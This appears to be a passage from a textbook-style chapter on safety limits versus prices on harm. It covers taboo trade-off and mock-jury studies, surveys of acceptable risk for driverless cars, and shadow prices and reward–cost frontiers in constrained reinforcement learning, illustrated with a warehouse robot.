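Communities differ in what they consider taboo. In the first experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), students from campus political groups judged routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and contentious ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the contentious ones. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either kind, though the sample included only 12 of them.

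### The hospital administrator

The second experiment is closer to a safety decision. Tetlock and colleagues had 228 people read about Robert, a health care manager at a large hospital. In half the versions, Robert could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on better equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. The researchers call the second kind of choice a tragic trade-off, because lives are at stake on both sides.

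They also varied what Robert chose, and whether he found the choice easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. The table shows average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spends the $1 million on other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Spends the $1 million on saving Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
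| Gives the only liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Gives the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating when he was choosing between lives, but worse of him for it when he was choosing between a life and money, even if he went on to save Johnny. They were most willing to punish him, for example by removing him from his job, when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs.

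The wording changed the speed and difficulty of the decision together, so participants may have objected to Robert's doubts rather than to the time he took. Only about 28 participants read each of the eight versions. The description of the money matters too, because the scenario doesn't mention the other patients whom better equipment and doctors would presumably save. A later review, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. If Robert had weighed Johnny against ten other sick children, many of the same participants would probably have wanted him to think hard.

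The later paper *Who is Willing to Sacrifice Sacred Values for Money and Social Status?* found that women reported more outrage than men when reading about decisions that compromised ethical values for money or status. This supports the general idea in a business setting, but it doesn't test the effect of long deliberation.

### Juries and companies that did the sums

A company that calculates the value of a safety improvement leaves a record of having weighed lives against money. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how 489 Americans eligible for jury service respond to such a record. They read about a car company that had not made a change to an electrical system that would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to award punitive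 damages, which punish the company and deter others, and how much.

Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand. A follow-up with 206 people added two more accounts. The figures come from Viscusi (2015), *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
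| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court's figure | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors thought they had to exceed the company's own figure to send it a message. The explanation in the last row reduced the median award, but only to the amount imposed on a company that had done no analysis.

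His accounts of the study differ on one point. The abstract of the 2000 paper reports that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but the 2015 article reports that it mainly made them larger.

The jurors' decisions also have a less damning interpretation. The company that did no analysis believed the risk was not significant, while the others had estimated the deaths and gone ahead. Many people think it is worse to leave a known danger in place than to overlook one. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to the study, MacCoun argues that the result may reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. He doubts that hindsight bias explains it, because every participant knew about the accident, and Viscusi did not show that those who read about an analysis thought the accident more likely.

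Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises the wider mock-jury research to which Viscusi contributed. Exxon funded much of this research while fighting a punitive award against it. Participants in several of the experiments read very short summaries that favoured the injured person, whereas a real defendant would present its own evidence. Punitive awards are also uncommon. Florida's courts made about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of them involved defective products. The mock-jury study is therefore reasonable evidence that a written price on life provokes people, but poor evidence of what a company would pay in damages for having one.

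Public bodies have faced the same reaction. In an analysis of air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency once tested the effect of valuing the deaths of people over 65 at 37% less than other deaths. Critics called this a "senior discount", and the agency dropped the idea after a public outcry. An official who remembers that episode has a good reason to write the next rule as a maximum pollutant concentration.

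### One behaviour described two ways

The warehouse operator could tell its robot to count each collision as a loss of 150 deliveries, or to have at most 0.06 collisions per shift. Either instruction can lead the robot to mix the slow and medium policies evenly, and if both do, the same number of workers get hurt either way. With the 150-delivery penalty, however, the even mixture only ties for best.

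A worker who reads the weight can see that the operator has compared her safety with deliveries. The cap looks more like a speed limit, and she can't tell from it that the operator chose 0.06 over 0.02 because the stricter figure would have meant six fewer deliveries per shift.

The cap would probably cause less anger, but this is an inference, because neither Tetlock and colleagues nor Viscusi tested a cap. The advantage might also disappear after an accident, when an injured worker's lawyer would soon ask who chose 0.06 and why. Robert's quick decision to spend the money elsewhere provoked almost as much outrage as his slow one.

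### Equal protection and easier enforcement

Caps also have advantages that don't depend on hiding anything, such as equal protection, the principle behind HSE's equity-based criterion. A price on harm doesn't guarantee equal protection, because companies buy less safety where it costs them more.

Suppose a regulator charges every warehouse £68 per collision, the average harm calculated earlier. A warehouse that earns £1 per delivery would run the medium policy, because switching to fast would earn it £8 more per shift but add about £27 in charges. A warehouse handling luxury goods might earn £10 per delivery, so it would choose the fast policy, which would earn it £80 more for the same £27 in charges. Its workers would have 0.50 collisions per shift instead of 0.10, only because they move more valuable boxes. A cap that applies to each warehouse would protect workers at both warehouses equally.

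Caps are usually easier to enforce as well. An inspector can compare the accident log with the limit and has to act only if the operator exceeds it. To collect a charge, the regulator needs an accurate count of collisions, and the operator saves money by hiding any of them. Under a cap, an operator well below the limit gains little from hiding a collision.

### When a cap beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the standard analysis of this choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator that knew exactly what safety costs could reach the same result with a price or a cap. Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator must choose before it knows the cost.

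The answer depends on two slopes. Let c be the rate at which the cost of avoiding one more collision rises as companies avoid more of them. Let b be the rate at which the benefit of avoiding one more collision falls. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost, then

average advantage of a price over a cap = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²).

The cap is better when b is larger than c, that is, when the benefit changes faster than the cost. The formula assumes that both slopes are roughly constant near the chosen point, that the error moves the whole cost curve up or down, and that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about harm.

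For example, suppose a regulator expects the best result if companies avoid 50 collisions a year. It thinks that avoiding one more would then cost £100 and prevent £100 of harm. The cost rises by £2 with each further collision avoided. The regulator can either require companies to avoid 50 collisions, which caps the number that still happen, or charge them £100 for each one that happens. Avoiding each collision then turns out to cost £40 more than expected.

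| | Every collision does £100 of harm (b = 0) | The benefit falls by £8 with each further collision avoided (b = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Best number to avoid at the true cost | 30 | 46 |
| Number avoided under the cap | 50 | 50 |
| Number avoided under the charge | 30 | 30 |
| Loss from using the cap | £400 | £80 |
| Loss from using the charge | £0 | £1,280 |

Companies facing the charge respond to the higher cost by avoiding only 30 collisions. This is the right response if each collision does the same harm however many others there are, but a bad one if harm rises steeply as collisions increase. A cap is clearly better for something like a toxic gas that is harmless below a certain concentration and deadly above it.

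Ordinary robot collisions are closer to the middle column of the table. A broken ankle is about as bad for a worker whether two or ten colleagues have broken theirs this year, so b is near zero and Weitzman's result favours a price. The case for a cap is stronger where failures compound, for instance if a few injuries in one night would overwhelm the only nearby clinic.

This also affects how we should judge the new shelving, which made collisions five times as frequent under a fixed weight. If that weight accurately measured the harm from a collision, Weitzman's analysis supports accepting the increase, because preventing collisions had become more expensive. Someone who still objects on the workers' behalf probably cares more about equal protection than efficiency.

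### What happens without a price

For decades, US agencies have put an explicit price on reductions in the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life. Britain's equivalent is the value of preventing a fatality. According to Viscusi, the estimates come mainly from the extra pay for riskier jobs. The Department of Transportation used a figure of $9.1 million in 2013, and its guidance gives $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars. The department uses this value to decide whether a safety rule, such as a standard for how much force a car's roof must withstand, is worth its cost.

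Refusing to put a price on life can leave people with less protection. In 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on warning workers about dangerous chemicals. The agency considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical costs from each death. On that basis the rule cost more than it was worth, and the White House budget office rejected it. When a new analysis valued each life at $3 million, about ten times as much, the benefits exceeded the costs and the government approved the rule.

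The opposite error is to spend enormous sums on very small risks. Viscusi repeats an example from the US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, in which a rule costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for 40 years, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculated that a driver who valued safety that highly would pay $48,077 extra for a car that cut the risk of death by 5%.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates of the cost-effectiveness of 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved.

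| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2.8 million |

The $2.8 million that buys one year of life through the median toxin control would buy about 147 years through the median medical measure. This comparison is partly misleading. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has pointed out that many of the most expensive toxin controls in such comparisons were proposals that agencies never adopted. Also, the money a chemical company saves on filters doesn't go to a hospital. Even so, an agency that sets each limit separately, without calculating a cost per life, cannot easily notice that one limit costs a hundred times as much per life saved as another.

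A cap of zero can be even worse. The Delaney clause, part of a 1958 US law on food additives, prohibits any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress put a similar ban in its 1960 law on colourings. In 1987 a federal court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not approve a cosmetic dye called Orange No. 17, although the agency had estimated its lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 19 billion. The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food, so it could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older and more dangerous one stayed on the market. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, but the rest still applies. In January 2025 the agency withdrew approval for the food colouring Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, though it said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans.

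The warehouse could have the same problem. If a regulator allowed robots no collisions at all, the slow policy would fail because it has 0.02 collisions per shift. The warehouse would have to keep its human-driven truck, which averages 0.05.

### Honest, or only less visible?

The best argument that a cap conceals something is that somebody set it by comparing harm with cost, and a reader can't see the comparison. Fiske and Tetlock describe how decision-makers who face taboo trade-offs avoid blame by obscuring the trade-off, delaying the decision or passing it to someone else. They expect open reasoning about the trade-off to be the least effective political strategy. If regulators choose caps to avoid blame, the public loses its chance to object to the trade-off.

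Outsiders can check a written price on harm, as a case against General Motors shows. After six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, a Los Angeles jury in 1999 awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. An engineer's memo had valued each death at $200,000, which made preventing fuel fires worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs put the cost of moving the fuel tank at $8.59. According to Viscusi, a proper value of $7 million per life would have made the change worth $77 per car, so the company should have made it. The memo outraged the jury, but it also let outsiders see that the company had valued a death too low. If the company had instead set a limit of 55 fire deaths for every five million cars, the same fuel tank could have passed with no price for anyone to challenge.

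The best argument for the cap is that the people at risk mostly want to know how much danger they face and what they can demand if it gets worse. A worker can hold the operator to a cap of 0.06 collisions per shift, whereas a price of 150 deliveries per collision would leave her risk dependent on the value of the boxes. Under a price, the operator may also in effect buy her injury, and she may reasonably reject that even if the price is high. On this view, a cap does conceal a trade of safety for deliveries, but it also stops the operator from trading away more safety when business improves.

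I find the argument for the cap strong enough to make it the binding rule, but the argument against it is a good reason to publish how the cap was chosen. Neither step requires the operator to pretend that safety was the only consideration. If a warehouse worker asks why the limit is 0.06 and not 0.02, the operator should tell them about the six deliveries. Viscusi's follow-up gives some hope that such an explanation helps, since mock jurors were least likely to punish the company that described what its analyses had achieved.

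## How well people can choose an acceptable risk level

Suppose a worker is told why the limit is 0.06 collisions per shift and replies that the workers who share the floor with the robot should set it. The operator could ask those workers to name a number, choose which of two limits they prefer, or say whether a particular number is too high. People are much better at some of these tasks than others, and researchers have often treated an answer to one as an answer to another.

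### What people do and what they say they accept

In a 1969 article, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk levels from accident statistics instead of asking people, an approach now called revealed preference. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of established activities. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of each activity's benefits. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as electricity supply. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

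The method can only work if people know the risks and have alternatives. Neither is certain for a worker who takes a job beside a robot, or even for someone who drives to work. In the British surveys behind DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. Their average guess, 11,402, was less than half the official figure, so it is hard to say that people have accepted the actual toll.

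In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept, a method called the expressed-preference approach. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants also said how much safer each one would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They thought most current risks were too high, but accepted higher risks from more beneficial activities. They set stricter standards for hazards that were dreaded, new or involuntary. Almost 40 years later, researchers repeated the study with a more varied group of Americans, who ranked the risks in nearly the same order.

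The two approaches give different results for ordinary driving. Starr's method treats the existing death rate as accepted, but lay people in the 1978 study and its repeat wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer, according to Liu, Wang and Vincent in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Most of these people presumably kept driving, but they may have had no safer way to get to work. A regulator therefore can't conclude from their answers that cars should be banned, or from their driving that they are content with the risk. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

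### Ten times the safety for nearly the same money

Researchers can also use a willingness-to-pay survey to ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk. Someone who would pay £10 to lower her own risk of death by 1 in 100,000 should be willing to pay close to £100 to lower it by 10 in 100,000, as long as both sums are small compared with her income.

In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked people how much they would pay to reduce a risk. They found that most of the surveys couldn't properly test whether answers depended on the size of the reduction. They then repeated a recently published survey and ran their own by telephone. The amounts people offered typically rose by a much smaller proportion than the reduction in risk did.

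If people offer £10 for the smaller reduction in risk and £15 for one ten times larger, the value of preventing a death is £1 million by the first answer and £150,000 by the second. A regulator could therefore make the same safety measure look worthwhile or wasteful by changing the size of the reduction it asks about.

Some respondents may refuse to put a price on life, but others have trouble with the numbers. In 2001 Isaac Lipkus and colleagues tested 463 highly educated Americans. Between 16% and 20% of them got the easiest questions wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk. People also misjudge risks stated with different denominators. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, students judged a cause of death to be riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

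A figure mentioned beforehand can also change people's answers. In a 1978 study of 41 causes of death, some participants were first told the yearly death toll from motor accidents, about 50,000, and others were told the toll from electrocution, about 1,000. Those given the smaller number gave much lower estimates for the other causes, but both groups ranked the causes in much the same order.

The operator has to mention some figure when it asks workers for a limit. Proposing ten collisions per 100 shifts may feel strict to a worker who first hears the fast policy's 50, but reckless to one who first hears the slow policy's two.

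### How safe a driverless car has to be

Surveys about driverless cars usually find that people want the cars to be safer than human drivers. In one of the most careful surveys, Liu, Wang and Vincent approached people in parks, shopping malls and other public places in South Korea and China and kept 1,048 usable responses. Each person considered either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and rated a series of statements, such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", from "never accept" to "fully accept".

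Nobody had to name a number. The researchers calculated the share of people who found each risk easy or fully acceptable, and fitted a curve of the form

share accepting = a − b × log(risk),

with separate values of a and b for each kind of vehicle. They could then read off the risk that any given share would accept. The table gives the results for half of the participants, in deaths per 10 million people per year.

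| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to half, human-driven vehicles | 100 | 21 |
| Acceptable to half, self-driving vehicles | 22 | 5 |
| Actual deaths on the roads | 850 | 1,880 |

Based on the first two rows, self-driving vehicles have to be a little over four times as safe as human-driven ones. Averaged over several acceptance rates, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, which Liu and colleagues summarise as 4–5 times. But if the comparison is with the actual death rate, they would have to be about 38 times as safe in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China. A multiple quoted from this survey is therefore ambiguous unless the comparison is given too.

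Setting the limit at the risk that half of the participants accept is also a choice. A regulator who wanted 80% of people to accept the risk would get a lower limit from the same curve, and the survey doesn't provide a way to decide which share is right.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) had already reported the fatality results from the same 499 Chinese participants, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the figure. A separate check, in which Liu and colleagues asked Korean students to rate how acceptable the risks of a taxi ride were from 1 to 10, is weaker than it looks.

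| Taxi | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| Human driver of average safety | 4.6 |
| Self-driving, as safe as the average driver | 4.0 |
| Self-driving, five times as safe | 4.6 |

The first and last rows match, which fits the claim that people want five times the safety. But the researchers didn't test a taxi that was twice as safe, or 20 times as safe. A fivefold improvement changed the average by only 0.6 points, so a twofold improvement might have produced nearly the same average. Similarly, a tenfold change in risk may barely change how much money people offer.

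### Why parity is not enough

Many drivers compare self-driving cars with themselves. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most drivers in an online American sample rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads.

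In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found in two national samples of Americans that people who thought more highly of their own driving wanted self-driving cars to be safer before they would ride in one. In a sample of 1,745, only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Part of the link between self-rating and demand for safety could come from the format, because respondents answered both questions on 100-point sliders and some people may prefer the high end.

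Shariff and colleagues then tested whether overconfidence causes the demand. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants rated their own driving at about the 61st percentile for safety, while the rest rated theirs at the 73rd. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their requirements for self-driving cars did not clearly change. Overconfidence can therefore explain only part of the demand.

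Distrust probably explains more. When Liu and colleagues told students in both countries that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver, the students still trusted its driving less than a taxi driver's. This difference statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk, but the researchers only measured trust and didn't change it, so they can't show that it was the cause. The students may have had good reason to doubt the claim, since a new vehicle has a much shorter record than human drivers. Someone who suspects that the real crash rate is double the advertised one would need a car advertised as twice as safe as the average driver to believe it was equally safe.

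Dread, novelty and lack of control matter here as they did in 1978. In a US survey for TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, three in four people wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong, and as many thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. A crash budget gives people neither control nor a say. Some people would reject any budget. *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, from hi-tech.ua, reports an American poll in which 32% would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe.

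Answers also depend on who is asked. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. It also notes that researchers ask how risky automated vehicles seem far more often than how risky human drivers seem. What people mean by "five times as safe" depends on how dangerous they think driving is now. Someone who believes the road toll is half its real size and wants a fifth of that is asking for a tenth of the real toll.

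### Three measures in one question

The wording of these surveys is easy to misunderstand. In their first survey, Shariff and colleagues defined safety as the percentage of the average driver's accidents that a car would avoid. On this scale, twice as safe is 50%, five times as safe is 80%, ten times is 90% and 100 times is 99%. The range from ten to 100 times as safe therefore covered only nine points on the slider. The scale also started at parity with the average driver, so respondents could not say that they would accept a slightly less safe car.

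The researchers suspected that many people had read the percentage as a rank among drivers, and they used ranks in their second survey, of 896 people. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 drivers have 100 crashes, and the ten worst drivers have 50 of them. The other 90 drivers are equally safe, with about 0.56 crashes each. A car that has one crash, the average, is safer than only the ten worst drivers. A car that matches the other 90 has 44% fewer crashes than average. So 90% of drivers could truthfully say they are better than average, but they couldn't all truthfully claim a high rank. The median respondent in the second survey claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

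The second survey had a new problem. It asked how much safer a car would need to be and gave examples in lifetime chances of death. A car 10% safer would change a 1 in 600 chance to 1 in 660, and one 50% safer would change it to 1 in 1,200. The second example halves the risk, but cutting it by 10% would give 1 in 667, so the examples don't follow one rule. Respondents then had to answer with a rank, on a scale whose top end was labelled "Only if it were 100% safe", so someone who chose 80 could have meant a car safer than 80% of drivers or one with 80% fewer deaths. Both surveys show that most people want more than parity, but a regulator shouldn't copy a threshold from either.

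### Methods that help

The easiest improvement is to use a fixed denominator. With options such as "two, six or ten collisions per 100 shifts", a worker can compare whole numbers and avoid the error in Yamagishi's experiment, though she still has to decide which number to choose. Liu and colleagues changed the denominator from one statement to the next, and acknowledge that people's trouble with very small numbers could have affected the curve. In China they also expressed the risks per kilometre driven and got a similar ratio between the two kinds of vehicle, so a poor format may distort a comparison less than it distorts a single number.

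Familiar comparisons can make a small number easier to picture. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* equates one in a million with 30 seconds in a year, or one centimetre in about ten kilometres. Comparisons between hazards are more likely to mislead. The same course says that the risk of a radiation release from a UK nuclear power station that kills 100 people is similar to the risk of dying while cycling ten miles. But the first is the chance of an accident that kills many people, and the second is the chance that a particular cyclist dies. The cyclist also chose to ride, which would have mattered to Fischhoff's participants. Comparing the robot with the truck it replaces avoids most of these differences.

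There is some experimental evidence that pictures help. In a study that Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham published in 2001, people who saw the risk as an array of dots gave offers roughly in proportion to the reduction, while people who saw no picture did not. They had presented early results at a workshop recorded in EPA's *Proceedings for Session 1* (1999). A computer survey of 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, also used visual and audio aids, but a reduction in risk five times as large raised the average offer by only about 60%.

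People don't have to name a number if they choose between concrete outcomes instead. Viscusi and two colleagues had a computer offer people two places to live, one with a higher risk of chronic bronchitis and the other with a higher risk of death in a car crash. The program changed the risks until the person had no preference. For the median person, a chance of bronchitis was about a third as bad as the same chance of a fatal crash. An operator could use this method to find out how workers compare a broken ankle with a bruised shin, but it would give only a ratio between harms, and the operator would need some other way to set the total.

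Another technique, chaining, splits a difficult question in two. People first say what they would pay to avoid a definite injury, then what risk of death they would accept to be cured of it, and the researcher combines the answers. Each question is easier, but the errors multiply, so if one answer is off by a factor of two and the other by a factor of three, the result can be off by a factor of six.

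Group deliberation gives people time to learn what the numbers mean and to hear from those who bear the risk. The British Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* used it to explore the "careful and competent" standard. Its two research questions were what the public thinks of that benchmark and how it would expect vehicles to demonstrate such driving. Neither requires anyone to choose a death rate. To test whether discussion helps people choose an acceptable rate, researchers could ask some groups to set a collision limit after hearing about a robot with two collisions per 100 shifts, and other groups after hearing about one with 50. If discussion helps, the two sets of groups should choose limits that are closer together than those of people who hear the same figures and answer alone.

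### What to ask the warehouse workers

The limit people choose will depend heavily on how the operator asks, so it shouldn't open with "What limit do you want?" It could describe several limits in the same units instead. With 730 shifts a year, limits of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 collisions per shift allow about 15, 44 and 73 collisions a year. If one collision in 1,000 causes a serious injury, these limits would allow about 15, 44 and 73 serious injuries a year across 1,000 identical warehouses.

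Nearly every worker can rank those three limits if nothing else differs, but the ranking is then trivial. It becomes informative when workers are also told how each limit would affect the work. A worker who accepts 44 injuries rather than 15 in return for something she values shows more about what risk she finds acceptable than one who just writes down 0.06.

Workers can also reject a limit, and the operator should ask them what they would accept instead. If most of them reject 73 and would accept 15, their answers narrow the range, but someone still has to choose between 20 and 44. The workers should know who will make that choice.

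## Showing what a budget costs through shadow prices and reward–cost frontiers

A worker choosing between limits of 15 and 44 collisions a year will want to know how much output she would lose under the stricter one. The shadow price gives this loss for a small change in the budget, but for a large change she needs the reward–cost frontier, which shows the highest attainable reward at each level of expected cost.

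### Why the multiplier is a price

Let V(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn within a budget of d, and let S(λ) be the highest score that any policy can reach on J_r − λ·J_c. A policy within the budget has J_c ≤ d, so for any λ of zero or more,

J_r ≤ J_r + λ(d − J_c) ≤ S(λ) + λd.

This also holds for the best policy within the budget, so V(d) ≤ S(λ) + λd. On a graph of reward against budget, the right-hand side is a line with slope λ, and the frontier lies on or below it.

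Most of these lines pass well above the frontier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that at each budget one of them touches it, provided that some policy costs strictly less than the budget. If the touching line at d has slope λ*, then for any other budget d′,

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

Loosening the budget by one unit therefore raises the reward by at most λ*, the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, and tightening it by one unit lowers the reward by at least λ*. Where the frontier is smooth, both limits become exact for small changes, so its slope is λ*. In the warehouse, the best score at λ = 150 is 37, so at a budget of 0.06 the line's height is 37 + 150 × 0.06 = 46, the number of deliveries the even mixture makes.

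### The shape of the frontier

The proof depends on the frontier being concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. It is concave because policies can be mixed. Suppose one policy is the best for a budget of d₁ and another is the best for d₂. If an operator randomly picks one of them before each shift, choosing the first with probability m, the average cost is at most m·d₁ + (1 − m)·d₂ and the average reward is m·V(d₁) + (1 − m)·V(d₂). The best policy for that intermediate budget must earn at least as much reward.

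Randomising is not always necessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the touching-line result to deterministic policies in tasks with continuous states and actions.

A concave frontier has diminishing returns, so each further collision allowed buys the same number of extra deliveries or fewer. The warehouse robot's frontier consists of straight segments:

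| Budget (collisions per shift) | Collisions per year | Best use of the three policies | Deliveries per shift | Deliveries lost per collision if tightened | Deliveries gained per collision if loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | – | None qualifies | – | – | – |
| 0.02 | 15 | Slow | 40 | Not possible | 150 |
| 0.04 | 29 | Three quarters slow, one quarter medium | 43 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.06 | 44 | Half slow, half medium | 46 | 150 | 150 |
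| 0.10 | 73 | Medium | 52 | 150 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 219 | Half medium, half fast | 56 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 365 | Fast | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The frontier has a kink at a budget of 0.10, so there is no single shadow price there. Any multiplier from 20 to 150 gives a line that touches the frontier at that point without crossing it. A developer who reports "a shadow price of 85" therefore misstates the effect of both tightening and loosening the budget. The decision-maker needs both slopes, 150 for tightening and 20 for loosening.

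A multiplier of zero is easy to misread as a sign of safety. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for automated driving, labels it "Safe (inactive constraint)", but "inactive" is the more reliable part of that label. For the warehouse robot, a budget of 0.60 is inactive and still lets it have 365 collisions a year. The zero means only that the operator could tighten the budget to 0.50 without losing any reward.

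### What the table does to an argument about 0.06

The table shows that the shadow price is the same, 150 deliveries per collision avoided, for budgets from 0.02 to 0.10. Someone who thinks avoiding a collision is worth more than 150 deliveries should therefore argue for 0.02, and someone who puts it between 20 and 150 should argue for 0.10. A budget of 0.06 probably sounds like a sensible middle position to people who haven't seen the table, but it suits only someone who values avoiding a collision at exactly 150 deliveries, and that person would be just as happy with 0.03 or 0.09.

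Anyone who proposes 0.06 therefore needs a reason from outside the table. The reason could be a tolerable injury rate, a price that rises with the risk, or a bargain between workers who want 0.02 and a manager who wants 0.10. The effect of new evidence on the limit depends on which reason was used. For example, a softer bumper would raise a limit based on injuries but might not change one set by bargaining.

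The table also shows that a manager who wants 0.30 instead of 0.10 would accept 146 more collisions a year in return for four more deliveries per shift, which is hard to defend. The operator can also use the table to compare slowing the robot down with other safety measures. If painting walkways would prevent collisions at a rate of 50 lost deliveries per collision, the operator should do that first.

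Shadow prices can also reveal inconsistent budgets. Suppose a second, identical warehouse has a budget of 0.30. Its workers face five times the collision rate, yet each collision prevented there would mean only 20 fewer deliveries, compared with 150 in the first warehouse. An operator who cared only about output could tighten the second budget by 0.04, loosen the first by 0.04, and gain about five deliveries per shift with the same total number of collisions. But the first warehouse would have 29 more collisions a year, and its workers could reasonably object. Tightening only the second budget is easier to justify.

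### Drawing a frontier by repeated training

Engineers can't list every possible policy for a real robot, so they have to estimate the frontier. The simplest way is to train at several budgets and measure the results. Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian algorithm at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it, as expected if the frontier is concave.

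Three budgets give a rough curve, and more budgets improve it only if the measurements are precise enough to separate neighbouring points. Across the same benchmark's easiest level, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three training runs and 22% with five. If the warehouse results varied as much, five runs at each budget could not distinguish 43 deliveries from 46. An engineer would do better to train many times at each of a few widely spaced budgets and join the points with straight lines. The operator can reach any point on a line by mixing the policies at its two ends.

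Sweeping through penalty weights also works, because the weights find the corners of the frontier and mixing fills in the lines between them.

In both cases the engineer should plot reward against the cost that the policy actually incurs. A policy trained with a budget of 40 that uses only 23 should be plotted at 23, because plotting it at 40 would make the looser budget look less productive than it is.

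### Policies that take the budget as an input

Retraining for every budget is slow, so some researchers train one policy that takes the budget as an input along with its observations. An operator can change the budget without retraining and trace the frontier by running the same policy at many budgets. This works only if the policy stays within the budget it is given.

The constrained decision transformer (CDT), a 2023 method, trains a neural network on logged episodes. It labels each step with the reward and cost still to come in the episode, and the network learns to predict the logged action from those labels and the recent history. To use the trained network, the operator enters a target reward and a target cost.

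Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this training teaches the network to match both targets, although the cost target is meant to be a limit. They also derive a bound on the gap between what the operator requests and what the policy delivers. The bound contains the term 1/α, where α is the lowest share of logged episodes that had the requested combination of reward and cost. When α is small, halving it nearly doubles the bound, so a request for high reward at low cost is least reliable where such episodes are rare.

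Lucky shifts in the training data can also cause a policy of this kind to exceed the requested cost. Suppose the warehouse's logs contain shifts under all three policies, and an operator requests 60 deliveries and no collisions. Only fast shifts reach 60 deliveries. They average 0.50 collisions each, but if collisions happen independently, about 61% of them have none. The network learns from these many matching examples to drive fast, so it also averages 0.50 collisions per shift.

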